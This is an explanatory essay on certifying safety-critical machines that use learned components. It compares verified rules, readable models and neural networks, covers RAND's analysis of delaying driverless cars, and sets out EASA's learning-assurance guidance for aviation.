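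The same method can cover very large systems if their parts are simple and alike. In 2011, Sarah Loos, Platzer and Ligia Nistor proved that cars with adaptive cruise control would not collide on a motorway, however many cars there were, even when new ones joined from a slip road. Each car needs to keep a safe distance only from the car ahead, so most of the work is proving that two cars won't collide. But the proof covers only cars that all obey the same rules, which some people in real traffic don't.

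### Learned decisions that a person can read

In the systems described so far, engineers wrote every rule. A machine can also learn its rules in a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree. The tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action.

Trees are hard to train by trial and error, because a small change in one question can alter everything below it. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that copies a tree from a trained network. The network first performs the task, and a program fits a tree to its choices. The tree then performs the task. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never encountered, so the program records what the network would have done in them, adds these examples and fits a new tree. The program gives more weight to situations where a wrong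 action would greatly worsen the result. After enough rounds, the developers can discard the network.

They tried VIPER on a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play. The tree had 31 nodes and so 16 possible endings. Each ending corresponds to a simple region of positions and speeds in which the tree always chooses the same action, so the researchers could use a solver to check the regions one at a time and prove that the tree never loses. They also proved that a tree could keep a pole balanced on a moving cart when it started near upright. For a fuller version of Pong, they used a tree of 769 nodes and proved only that small changes in its inputs would not alter its action in the states they checked. All these trees received positions and speeds as numbers and did not have to work them out from images.

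In the same year, Abhinav Verma and colleagues used short programs instead of trees to drive a car in a racing simulator. A typical program adds up multiples of the car's present error, its accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, with different multiples for different parts of the track. Control engineers have used formulas like this for decades and have established ways to analyse them. The researchers could prove limits on the steering commands, but not that the car would stay on the track, because that would have required a model of the car and the road.

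A Gaussian process keeps its measurements and predicts new values from the ones most similar to the case at hand. It also estimates how wrong it might be. Suppose engineers expect a car's brakes to achieve 6 m/s², with a typical spread of 1. They measure 7 m/s² once, at a road temperature of 1 °C. If k is the similarity between that temperature and another, from 0 to 1, then

prediction = 6 + k·(7 − 6), spread = √(1 − k²)

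At 3 °C, k might be 0.9, which gives 6.9 with a spread of 0.44. At 30 °C it might be 0.1, which gives 6.1 with a spread of 0.99, so the engineers have learned almost nothing about hot roads from the single measurement. Anyone can trace a prediction back to the measurements behind it. In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method to tune a small drone's controller in flight, trying only settings that were very likely to be safe.

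The method can fail because it relies on a measure of similarity that the engineers choose. Temperatures of −1 °C and 3 °C are equally close to 1 °C, so at −1 °C the method again predicts 6.9 with a spread of 0.44, even though the road may be icy and the brakes may achieve only 2. Gaussian processes also become slow with large amounts of data, because the computation in their standard form grows with the cube of the number of measurements. They are much better suited to tuning a few settings on a drone than to processing camera images with thousands of pixels.

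### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write control programs too. In 2025, Max Liu and colleagues had one propose programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers, and then improved the programs by automated search. In a related method that Qinglong Hu and colleagues published that year, a model receives numbers and pictures showing how its program behaved, then tries to improve it. One of their tasks was to land a simulated spacecraft. People can inspect the programs from both methods, but the developers chose them by their scores in simulation, which does not prove that they are safe.

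A language model that writes a program to replace a neural network is itself a neural network, and usually a far larger one. As with VIPER, the program can be inspected even though the network that produced it is opaque. A certifier can therefore judge the program without knowing how the model produced it. Chiatti and colleagues describe an extreme case. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, can't explain why it proposes a particular step in a mathematical proof, but it writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a separate program checks every step, so the proofs can be verified without an explanation.

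A control program needs a similar check. Suppose a language model writes the emergency-braking guard from the earlier example and has it brake when the gap falls to the car's stopping distance. A reviewer might approve this, forgetting that the car keeps moving between the guard's checks of the gap. A solver that accounts for this delay would find the error. If the model also wrote the specification and left out the delay, the solver would prove the program correct, but the car could still hit the obstacle.

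*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends treating language models as assistants whose work others have to check, including any specifications they write. Engineers should confirm that a generated specification is consistent, that a system could satisfy it, and that each part comes from a real requirement. The last check needs a person who understands what the system is for.

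Even readable code may contain a constant, such as 0.37, that nobody can explain, because the search kept whatever value scored best. An investigator could find the line that caused an accident and still not know why the number was there. This would trouble Winfield, but less than a neural network would, because an engineer can change the number and work out the consequences.

If a language model writes the program before release, people can review and test it. Some robots instead have a language model write new code for each instruction they receive, as in *Code as Policies*, a method Google researchers published in 2022. Nobody reads that code before it runs, so safety depends on automatic checks and on a guard that limits what the code can do. The code may also call a neural network to locate objects, so a person could read every line and still not know what the robot will do.

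### Networks that perceive and rules that decide

Many developers want a more controlled form of this combination, in which a neural network turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a symbolic program decides what to do about them. The program can be one of the verified agents or controllers above. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues for this division because safety requirements concern objects and distances, while a network's inputs are pixels.

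Engineers can then prove, for example, that the car brakes whenever the list contains a pedestrian within stopping distance, but not that the list contains every pedestrian. They have to assume that it does, just as Dennis and colleagues had to assume that their rescue robot's sensors were correct. This assumption is much harder to justify for a neural network than for a switch under a tray.

The connection between the two parts can lose information. Suppose the network gives an object a score of 0.90 for "plastic bag" and 0.07 for "pedestrian". If it passes only the most likely answer to the rules, the car drives on. It could instead pass on every plausible answer. Engineers might run the network on 1,000 labelled images and find that the true answer scores below 0.04 in only 10 of them. If the network then reports everything that scores at least 0.04, its list will include the true answer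 about 99% of the time, as long as new images resemble the labelled ones. The car would now brake for this bag and many others, and 1% is still far too many missed pedestrians for a car with no other protection.

Chiatti and colleagues rank other ways of constraining a network with rules by how strong an assurance each gives. Developers can penalize the network during training for breaking a rule, which makes violations rarer but doesn't exclude them. They can also add a final layer that gives zero probability to any output that breaks the rule. This layer guarantees that the output has a permitted form, such as a route that uses only existing roads, but a permitted route may still be a bad one.

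A hybrid makes accidents easier to investigate. If the log shows that the list included the pedestrian, the fault lies in the rules or the brakes. If the pedestrian was missing from the list, the fault lies in perception, and the investigator still has to find out why the network missed them.

Winfield had already considered this kind of system in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote. The paper predicted that most real-world AI systems would use statistical methods, including machine learning, at least for sensing and movement. It recommended symbolic methods for limited domains where designers can predict the situations that will arise, because they have to write anything resembling common sense by hand. It also warned that machine learning is likely to be unsuitable for critical systems because it is a black box, even if developers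 use it only in low-level parts.

If that warning is right, Winfield's advice also rules out hybrids and limits designers to machines whose sensors can measure, without a neural network, whatever the rules refer to. A satellite can measure the pressure in a fuel line, and a warehouse robot can measure the distance to a wall with a laser. A car that has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag needs more than such measurements, and none of the proofs above covers that part of its task.

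## What is lost by avoiding neural networks?

Developers who follow Winfield's advice and avoid neural networks may have to accept machines that do less or arrive later.

Luke Muehlhauser, whose essay Winfield quoted, described the first of these losses in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He wrote it in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and which he then ran. He summarised what he called a common view, that the methods that predict best, such as neural networks, are usually hard to interpret, while readable ones, such as decision trees and linear formulas, usually predict less well. He thought safety-critical systems should put reliability before capability, and saw an opportunity to invest disproportionately in transparent methods. But he also asked whether those methods stay transparent as they grow.

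### Does a large system of rules stay readable?

Muehlhauser thought that 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 variables, but he wasn't sure this would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 variables. A user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement, which may not be possible with the rules. His comparison didn't include neural networks, whose units don't come with names.

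A set of rules gets harder to review as it grows because the rules affect one another. The home robot with two rules went back and forth forever, although each rule made sense on its own. A system of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs to check, and one of 100,000 has about 5 billion. A reviewer who spent a second on each pair would need 158 years, and would still miss conflicts among three rules.

Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year. The company had to develop a more structured way of writing the rules to keep the program maintainable.

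Tracing one decision is much easier than reviewing the whole system. A decision tree with a million endings needs only about 20 yes-or-no questions to reach any of them, so an accident investigator could follow the path in minutes, but a certifier would have to consider all million endings. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a similar case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days by adding up 4,456 terms, each of which a doctor can read as a graph. They acknowledge that experts could not carefully examine so many terms, but fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient.

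Even short models can be hard to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites research that people can handle only about seven items at once. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

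A commenter in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's essay, made the related objection that programmers who read code believe its comments and variable names, and so skip tests they would otherwise have run. Another replied with the example of quicksort, a common method of sorting lists. It is fast on nearly every list, so a tester who tries 1,000 random lists will find nothing wrong. Someone who knows how it works can construct a list of a million items that could take around a trillion steps to sort, instead of 20 million.

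This suggests an answer to Muehlhauser. Nobody can understand 100,000 rules by reading them, but engineers can still trace individual decisions and use a program to look for conflicts. They can also more easily state what they want to check, because the rules refer to named things. Without tools for tracing and conflict checking, a very large rule base could be almost as opaque to a certifier as a neural network.

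### Recognising pictures

Neural networks have their clearest advantage in image recognition. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The winning network, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, missed the right answer on 15.3% of the photographs. The runner-up, which relied on image features chosen by its designers, missed it on 26.2%. By 2021, the best networks missed it on about 1%.

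Researchers who avoid trained neural networks have mostly worked on easier problems. In 2019, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues sorted small photographs into ten categories with 89% accuracy, the best result they knew of without a trained neural network. Ordinary networks get well over 95% of the same photographs right. The 2019 method compares each new picture with thousands of training pictures using a complicated formula, so it isn't interpretable either.

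Others have kept the network but made part of its computation visible. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so people can see how much each patch contributed. It missed the right answer on 12.4% of ImageNet photographs. That would have won the ImageNet competition in 2012, but it was well behind the best networks when they published it in 2019.

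In the same year, Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published a network that identifies birds by pointing to similar parts of training photographs, such as a wing or a beak. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they compared it with. But a neural network still computes how similar the parts are, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues later found that changes as slight as compressing the image file could alter the result.

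These designs show that a system can gain some readability while losing little accuracy. They would not satisfy Winfield, because each contains a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

### Predicting from tables

Many high-stakes decisions depend on tables of measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, instead of pictures. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must always conflict. She says simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the columns of a table have a clear meaning.

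Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
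- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The two methods have similar rates of both kinds of error, and a clerk has far fewer chances to make a mistake with the rules. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one.

CORELS finds such short lists by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

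With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Three rules with 35% error would score 0.38, which is better than the 0.40 for ten rules with 30% error. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, though the program solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

The example is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also found that it was right only about 65% of the time. If nobody can predict an outcome well from the available information, a complicated model can't do much better than a simple one.

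Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the performance of the methods her team tried differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. Being able to do this is an advantage of readable models that a comparison on fixed data can't measure.

### The asthma rule

The study by Caruana and colleagues is a better test because it describes a case in which researchers rejected a neural network. In the 1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The neural networks were the most accurate. But another method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

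Pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because they were predicted to be at low risk would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they chose a less accurate formula whose weights they could read.

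Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a readable model that was more flexible. It gives each patient a score

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

where b is a baseline and each f is a curve learned from the data. It also includes a few terms for pairs of measurements. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. An average patient scores about −2.2, which means a 10% risk. For someone aged 86 with a temperature above 41.5 °C, the model adds about 0.35 for age and 1 for fever. If everything else is average, the score is −0.85 and the risk is 30%. A doctor who sees that the asthma curve lowers the risk can set it to zero or redraw it.

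The table gives each method's AUC on the pneumonia data and the readmission task. For pneumonia, AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
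| Sum of curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Sum of curves with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable models matched or nearly matched the opaque ones, but Caruana and colleagues didn't train a new neural network for this comparison. They report that earlier neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put the networks roughly level with the best readable model. On another pneumonia dataset, an earlier network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

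### Newer models for tables

Neural networks used to have little advantage on data in tables. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based methods still outperformed them on medium-sized tables. Foundation models for tables, which are large networks trained in advance on many artificial tables, have changed this. The best known is TabPFN, described in a 2025 article in *Nature*. A user gives it a new table with some of the answers filled in, and it predicts the rest without further training.

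*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on 49 datasets. TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost scored 0.828, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a later version of TabPFN beat CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers would default.

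Both studies compare opaque models with each other. Boosted trees aren't neural networks, but they combine too many trees for anyone to follow a prediction. There is less evidence on how readable models compare. *TabPFN* (2025) found that its network sometimes beat LASSO, a readable method that keeps only a few inputs, even on data that met LASSO's assumptions exactly. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), TabPFN had an AUC of 0.885 on a breast-cancer dataset, while logistic regression had 0.852 and beat both XGBoost and CatBoost. On another medical dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 1.000 and TabPFN had 0.952.

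Rudin's claim is therefore less secure than when she made it, but the differences are still small compared with those in image recognition. TabPFN is also opaque, although *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure in its internal values. A hospital or bank may often be better off keeping a model its staff can inspect than giving it up for a gain of two or three hundredths.

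### Why cars and care robots are hard cases

The pneumonia data included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. The model received these findings as entries in a table, after a person or another system had interpreted the X-rays. Simple models work well on tables largely because the columns already describe what matters.

A car's camera provides only pixels. The system must turn them into a description such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" before it can apply a human-readable rule, and a person can't write those descriptions by hand ten times a second.

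One of the best pedestrian detectors built without neural networks, published by Shanshan Zhang, Rodrigo Benenson and Bernt Schiele in 2015, missed about 18% of the reasonably large and visible pedestrians in a standard collection of dashboard video. (This is an average over several settings, since a detector that raises more false alarms misses fewer people.) By the following year, detectors that used neural networks had reduced the figure to below 10%. Neither rate would be low enough for a car that relied on a single image, but a developer who gives up neural networks starts with a much higher one.

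Care robots have the same difficulty. The home robot with 31 rules didn't need a neural network to interpret camera images because the house had more than 50 sensors, whose readings showed when someone was on the sofa. But a robot that has to notice that a person has fallen, or pick up the right box of tablets from a cluttered table, must recognise things that no simple sensor measures. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the surroundings, for example by putting a machine on rails or a printed code on every box, but they can't do that to a whole city.

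How much is lost by following Winfield's advice therefore depends on the machine. An aircraft autopilot loses little because its instruments already measure speed and height, but a driverless car might not be possible without neural networks.

### The case for going slowly

Avoiding neural networks would also slow development, as Winfield himself acknowledged. In his 2017 post, he argued that people trust complex machinery because the experts who run it will know why something failed and stop it from happening again. He complained that the engineering methods used to prove an autopilot safe were not being applied to medical-diagnosis systems, care robots, delivery drones and probably driverless cars. Proceeding in small steps, with certification required by law, would give engineers time to develop such methods before people came to depend on the machines.

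Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, argued in the same year that waiting can kill people too. In *The Enemy of Good*, they compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They concluded that waiting did not save lives in the long term under any conditions they explored, and that in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

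RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios for the United States:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | Already so at release |
| Driverless share of travel reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
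| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

D × s × g

where D is the number of road deaths there would otherwise be, s the share of miles that driverless cars drive, and g how much safer they are. Suppose D stays at 37,000, about the US figure for 2016, and s and g rise in straight lines between the dates above. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives and late release about 400,000. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumes that people will travel more, but the ratio is almost the same.

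Only about 53,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. By 2040, the safer cars are used for 40% of journeys under early release, whereas late release has only just begun.

### What the delay argument assumes

Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve; the user supplies those figures. If the early cars in the simplified version stayed only 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 89,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than a late release would save, so the argument for releasing them early depends on continued improvement.

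Kalra and Groves thought that rapid improvement was implausible without widespread use. Waymo's record is some evidence against this. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers where they operate, and its fleet has only about 3,000 vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. So a company may be able to make its cars much more than 10% better than human drivers before selling them to everyone. But if Waymo's cars are now that safe, holding them back leads to more deaths than holding back the mediocre cars in RAND's first scenario. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, estimates that tens of thousands of lives could be saved each year.

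The amount of driving matters as well. Cars that are 10% safer per mile save nobody if people travel 11% further because of them. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports experts' concern that driverless taxis will draw passengers from public transport, which is safer still. Hatlestad, a campaigner, says in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026) that Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes per mile in which an airbag deployed. If each trip takes twice the miles, that becomes 64% fewer per trip, which is still a large improvement. Under the same assumption, a car only 10% safer per mile would have 80% more crashes per trip.

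An average can also hide who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman imagines that driverless cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by cars running red lights. He thinks people would be right to reject this. He regards a lower death rate as only one of several minimum standards, which also include no significant increase in risk for any group of road users. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly notes that society might not accept fewer deaths overall if more cyclists died.

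Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else. She thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time; RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the research. Something like the halt she warned of happened to Cruise, Waymo's main rival. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

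In the simplified model, if certification delays everything by one year, the country loses one year of the full benefit by 2070, or roughly 27,000 lives. Certification would save about that many lives if it removed a one-in-five chance of a crash that stopped the whole industry for five years, but nobody knows the real probability of such a crash.

Winfield also asks for much more than a year's delay for certification. If developers may not use neural networks, they must wait until somebody finds another way to recognise pedestrians, which could take decades. The delay argument is therefore stronger against giving up neural networks than against regulating them. It applies mainly to machines that replace something dangerous, such as human driving. Postponing a care robot might leave people without help they need, but it wouldn't leave 37,000 deaths a year unprevented.

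### Is a readable but less accurate system safer?

The researchers who chose the less accurate pneumonia formula thought the loss of accuracy was worth accepting, and the asthma rule shows why they may have been right. A model that learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk would have scored better on the hospital's own records, because those patients really had died less often. The fault would have appeared only when doctors started sending them home.

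Suppose past records suggest that an opaque model would wrongly send home 1,000 of every 100,000 patients, and a readable model 1,200. If the opaque model also has a hidden fault, like the asthma rule, that harms another 500, the readable model is safer as long as reviewers find and remove the same fault from it. If there is no such fault, choosing the readable model harms 200 more patients. On these invented figures, the readable model is the safer choice if the chance of a hidden fault is above 40%.

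Reviewers won't always find the fault. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference talk, Caruana said that the newer model had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk. The team in the 1990s had missed this because they were reading a rule-based system to guess what another model had learned, and that system happened not to produce rules about chest pain or heart disease.

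For a pedestrian detector, the same reasoning usually favours the network. If the readable alternative misses twice as many people, a hidden fault in the network would have to be very common or very harmful to outweigh those extra misses. Engineers can reduce that risk with tests and safeguards.

Rudin suggested a rule that takes account of this. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes it, nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Her weaker version would require a company that sells a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Either version would make COMPAS harder to justify, since a model made of three rules does as well. A neural network that interprets camera images would probably be allowed, although Winfield's advice would exclude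 it. Its developers would still have to show that it was safe enough to use.

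## What do certifiers now require of trained networks?

No aviation authority has finished its rules for neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in setting out its expectations, and its guidance shows most clearly how a certifier can deal with a system whose workings nobody can interpret. Cars and medical devices come under other rules, some of which have already allowed trained networks to be used.

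### Why software standards do not fit

For software on aircraft, manufacturers usually follow the DO-178C standard, which depends on traceability. Every requirement must lead to code that fulfils it, and all the code must lead back to a requirement. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must also test that the software meets each requirement.

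In the braking rule, a reviewer can trace the line that computes v²/(2a) to the requirement behind it. If she finds a line with no requirement, somebody must justify or remove it, because it might do something nobody asked for. She can't trace a camera network's behaviour this way, because its code is a short loop that multiplies and adds, whatever the developers trained it to recognise, and no requirement explains why one of its weights is 0.212 and not 0.213.

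The standard's check that tests are thorough also fails for neural networks. Developers of critical software must show that their tests ran every line and, at higher levels, took every branch both ways. In ordinary software, this forces testers to find the inputs that trigger each special case. In a network, a single photograph runs every line, and it takes both branches of max(0, z) because it switches some units on and others off. Engineers can therefore reach full coverage with one test and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph.

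Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, therefore calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. Engineers can still write requirements for the whole system, such as detecting another aircraft 3 kilometres away, and EASA expects them to. But they cannot trace those requirements to the network's weights.

### Learning assurance, step by step

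EASA replaces the missing part of the chain with learning assurance. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024) defines this as planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained component must also meet its requirements, generalise to inputs it has not seen and be robust.

Suppose a company wants approval for a neural network that uses camera images to warn the pilots of a small aircraft about other traffic. It first defines the operating domain, which EASA wants described at two levels. For the whole system, the domain might be daylight flight below 3,000 metres with at least 5 kilometres of visibility (these figures are invented). For the network, the company adds conditions that matter only to a camera, such as the angle of the sun. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*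 (2026), an unsigned essay on EASA's latest draft, explains that EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer can't trace a warning back to a rule, but she can check that it occurred in conditions the company had declared.

The data come next, and they have to represent the whole domain. Even a large collection of images can contain too few examples of rare combinations of conditions. If 5% of flying takes place at dusk, 5% in haze and 10% over mountains, and 10% of the other aircraft are more than 3 kilometres away, all four conditions occur together in about one image in 40,000, assuming they are independent. A random collection of 100,000 images would contain two or three. The company has to find and fill such gaps, check the labels, and keep the training images separate from those for the final test.

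During training, the company records its choices, including the network's layout and the error score, and keeps every version under configuration control. Otherwise, nobody could later establish which data produced the network on the aircraft.

Verification then has to show that the network will do about as well on new images as on the test images. EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse it could do. One simple bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

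true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the number of independent test images. If the network is wrong on 2% of 10,000 images, the company can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3.2%. But if the images are video frames from only 100 flights, and frames from one flight are nearly identical, n is closer to 100 and the limit rises to about 14%. The bound also assumes that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as the test.

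The company then converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers less precisely, and has to verify it again there. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA's process looks like a W because it has two Vs, the first for data and learning and the second for implementation.

EASA also requires explainability. Pilots need to know enough about a warning to act on it in time. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more detail about how the network produced it, and the system has to record data for them. The guidance therefore partly meets Winfield's demand on behalf of investigators. But EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the black box, and in that case expects them to reduce the remaining risk.

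### How critical a network may be

EASA will initially consider neural networks only for certain jobs, to limit the damage a wrong answer can do. In aviation, each piece of equipment has a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Trained on labelled data | Trained on unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | Not accepted | Not accepted |
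| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

Supervised learning means learning from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning means looking for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA set the limits because there is little operating experience and because some of the hardest objectives still lack an agreed means of compliance at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limits.

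The limits also make testing feasible. On large airliners, the usual target for major failures is about one per 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/p rule, testers need 300,000 hours without a failure to support that figure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would log those hours in four months, but would need over 3,000 years to support the target for catastrophic failures.

### From guidance to rules

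EASA has already imposed its guidance on applicants. After receiving a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft, it issued a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that existing rules don't adequately cover. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first edition of the concept paper.

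EASA is developing general rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the notice as a response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to Unmanned Airspace, the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning in two kinds of role. In an assistance role (Level 1), the system informs or advises a person, who decides and acts. In a teaming role (Level 2), the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.

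EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it would not permit learning during operation in certified environments "at this stage". Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that developers must train offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. EASA thus avoids the problem of systems that learn in service by excluding them, whereas the FDA's change plans also cover some later versions.

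The pilots' association ECA agrees with Winfield about opacity. It told Halldale that black-box systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation, and that people must remain the sole decision-makers. EASA's teaming role would allow a system to decide and act under supervision, so ECA and EASA disagree about who may make decisions as well as about transparency.

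The proposal was open for public comment for three months. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still moving towards these domain-specific requirements, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Until they are final, applicants know roughly what EASA will ask for but not the exact wording.

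### Avoiding networks does not avoid assurance

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft third edition of its concept paper for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

The inclusion of symbolic AI is relevant to Winfield's advice to use AI without neural networks. EASA observed in the second edition that some applicants were turning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's high safety standards. But *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists these methods, including expert systems, among the kinds of AI "requiring guidance".

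*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains why. In a traditional program, people write every rule into the code and can trace each one. In a knowledge-based system, a reasoning engine draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, and some of those conclusions may surprise the people who wrote the facts and rules, much as could happen with the home robot's two rules. Developers have to show that the knowledge is correct and complete, much as network developers do for their data.

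Winfield's alternatives would therefore fall under different requirements. The braking rule with a fixed deceleration is ordinary software, which existing standards cover. The new guidance on symbolic AI would probably apply to an agent that reasons from beliefs to plans. A decision tree copied from a trained network comes from data, so it counts as machine learning. Its developers would need learning assurance, although they would find explainability much easier to achieve.

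The essay also describes net safety benefit, an idea that would let EASA lower the required assurance by one level for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, unless its failure could be catastrophic. Developers would then get some credit for the harm their systems prevent, which Kalra and Groves thought cautious regulators of driverless cars neglected. At Level 3, an independent system could replace the person monitoring the AI, an arrangement that resembles a runtime safeguard.

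### The joint industry standard

EASA tells developers what to show but leaves most of the methods open. Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that how to achieve the objectives is an open question, because EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes.

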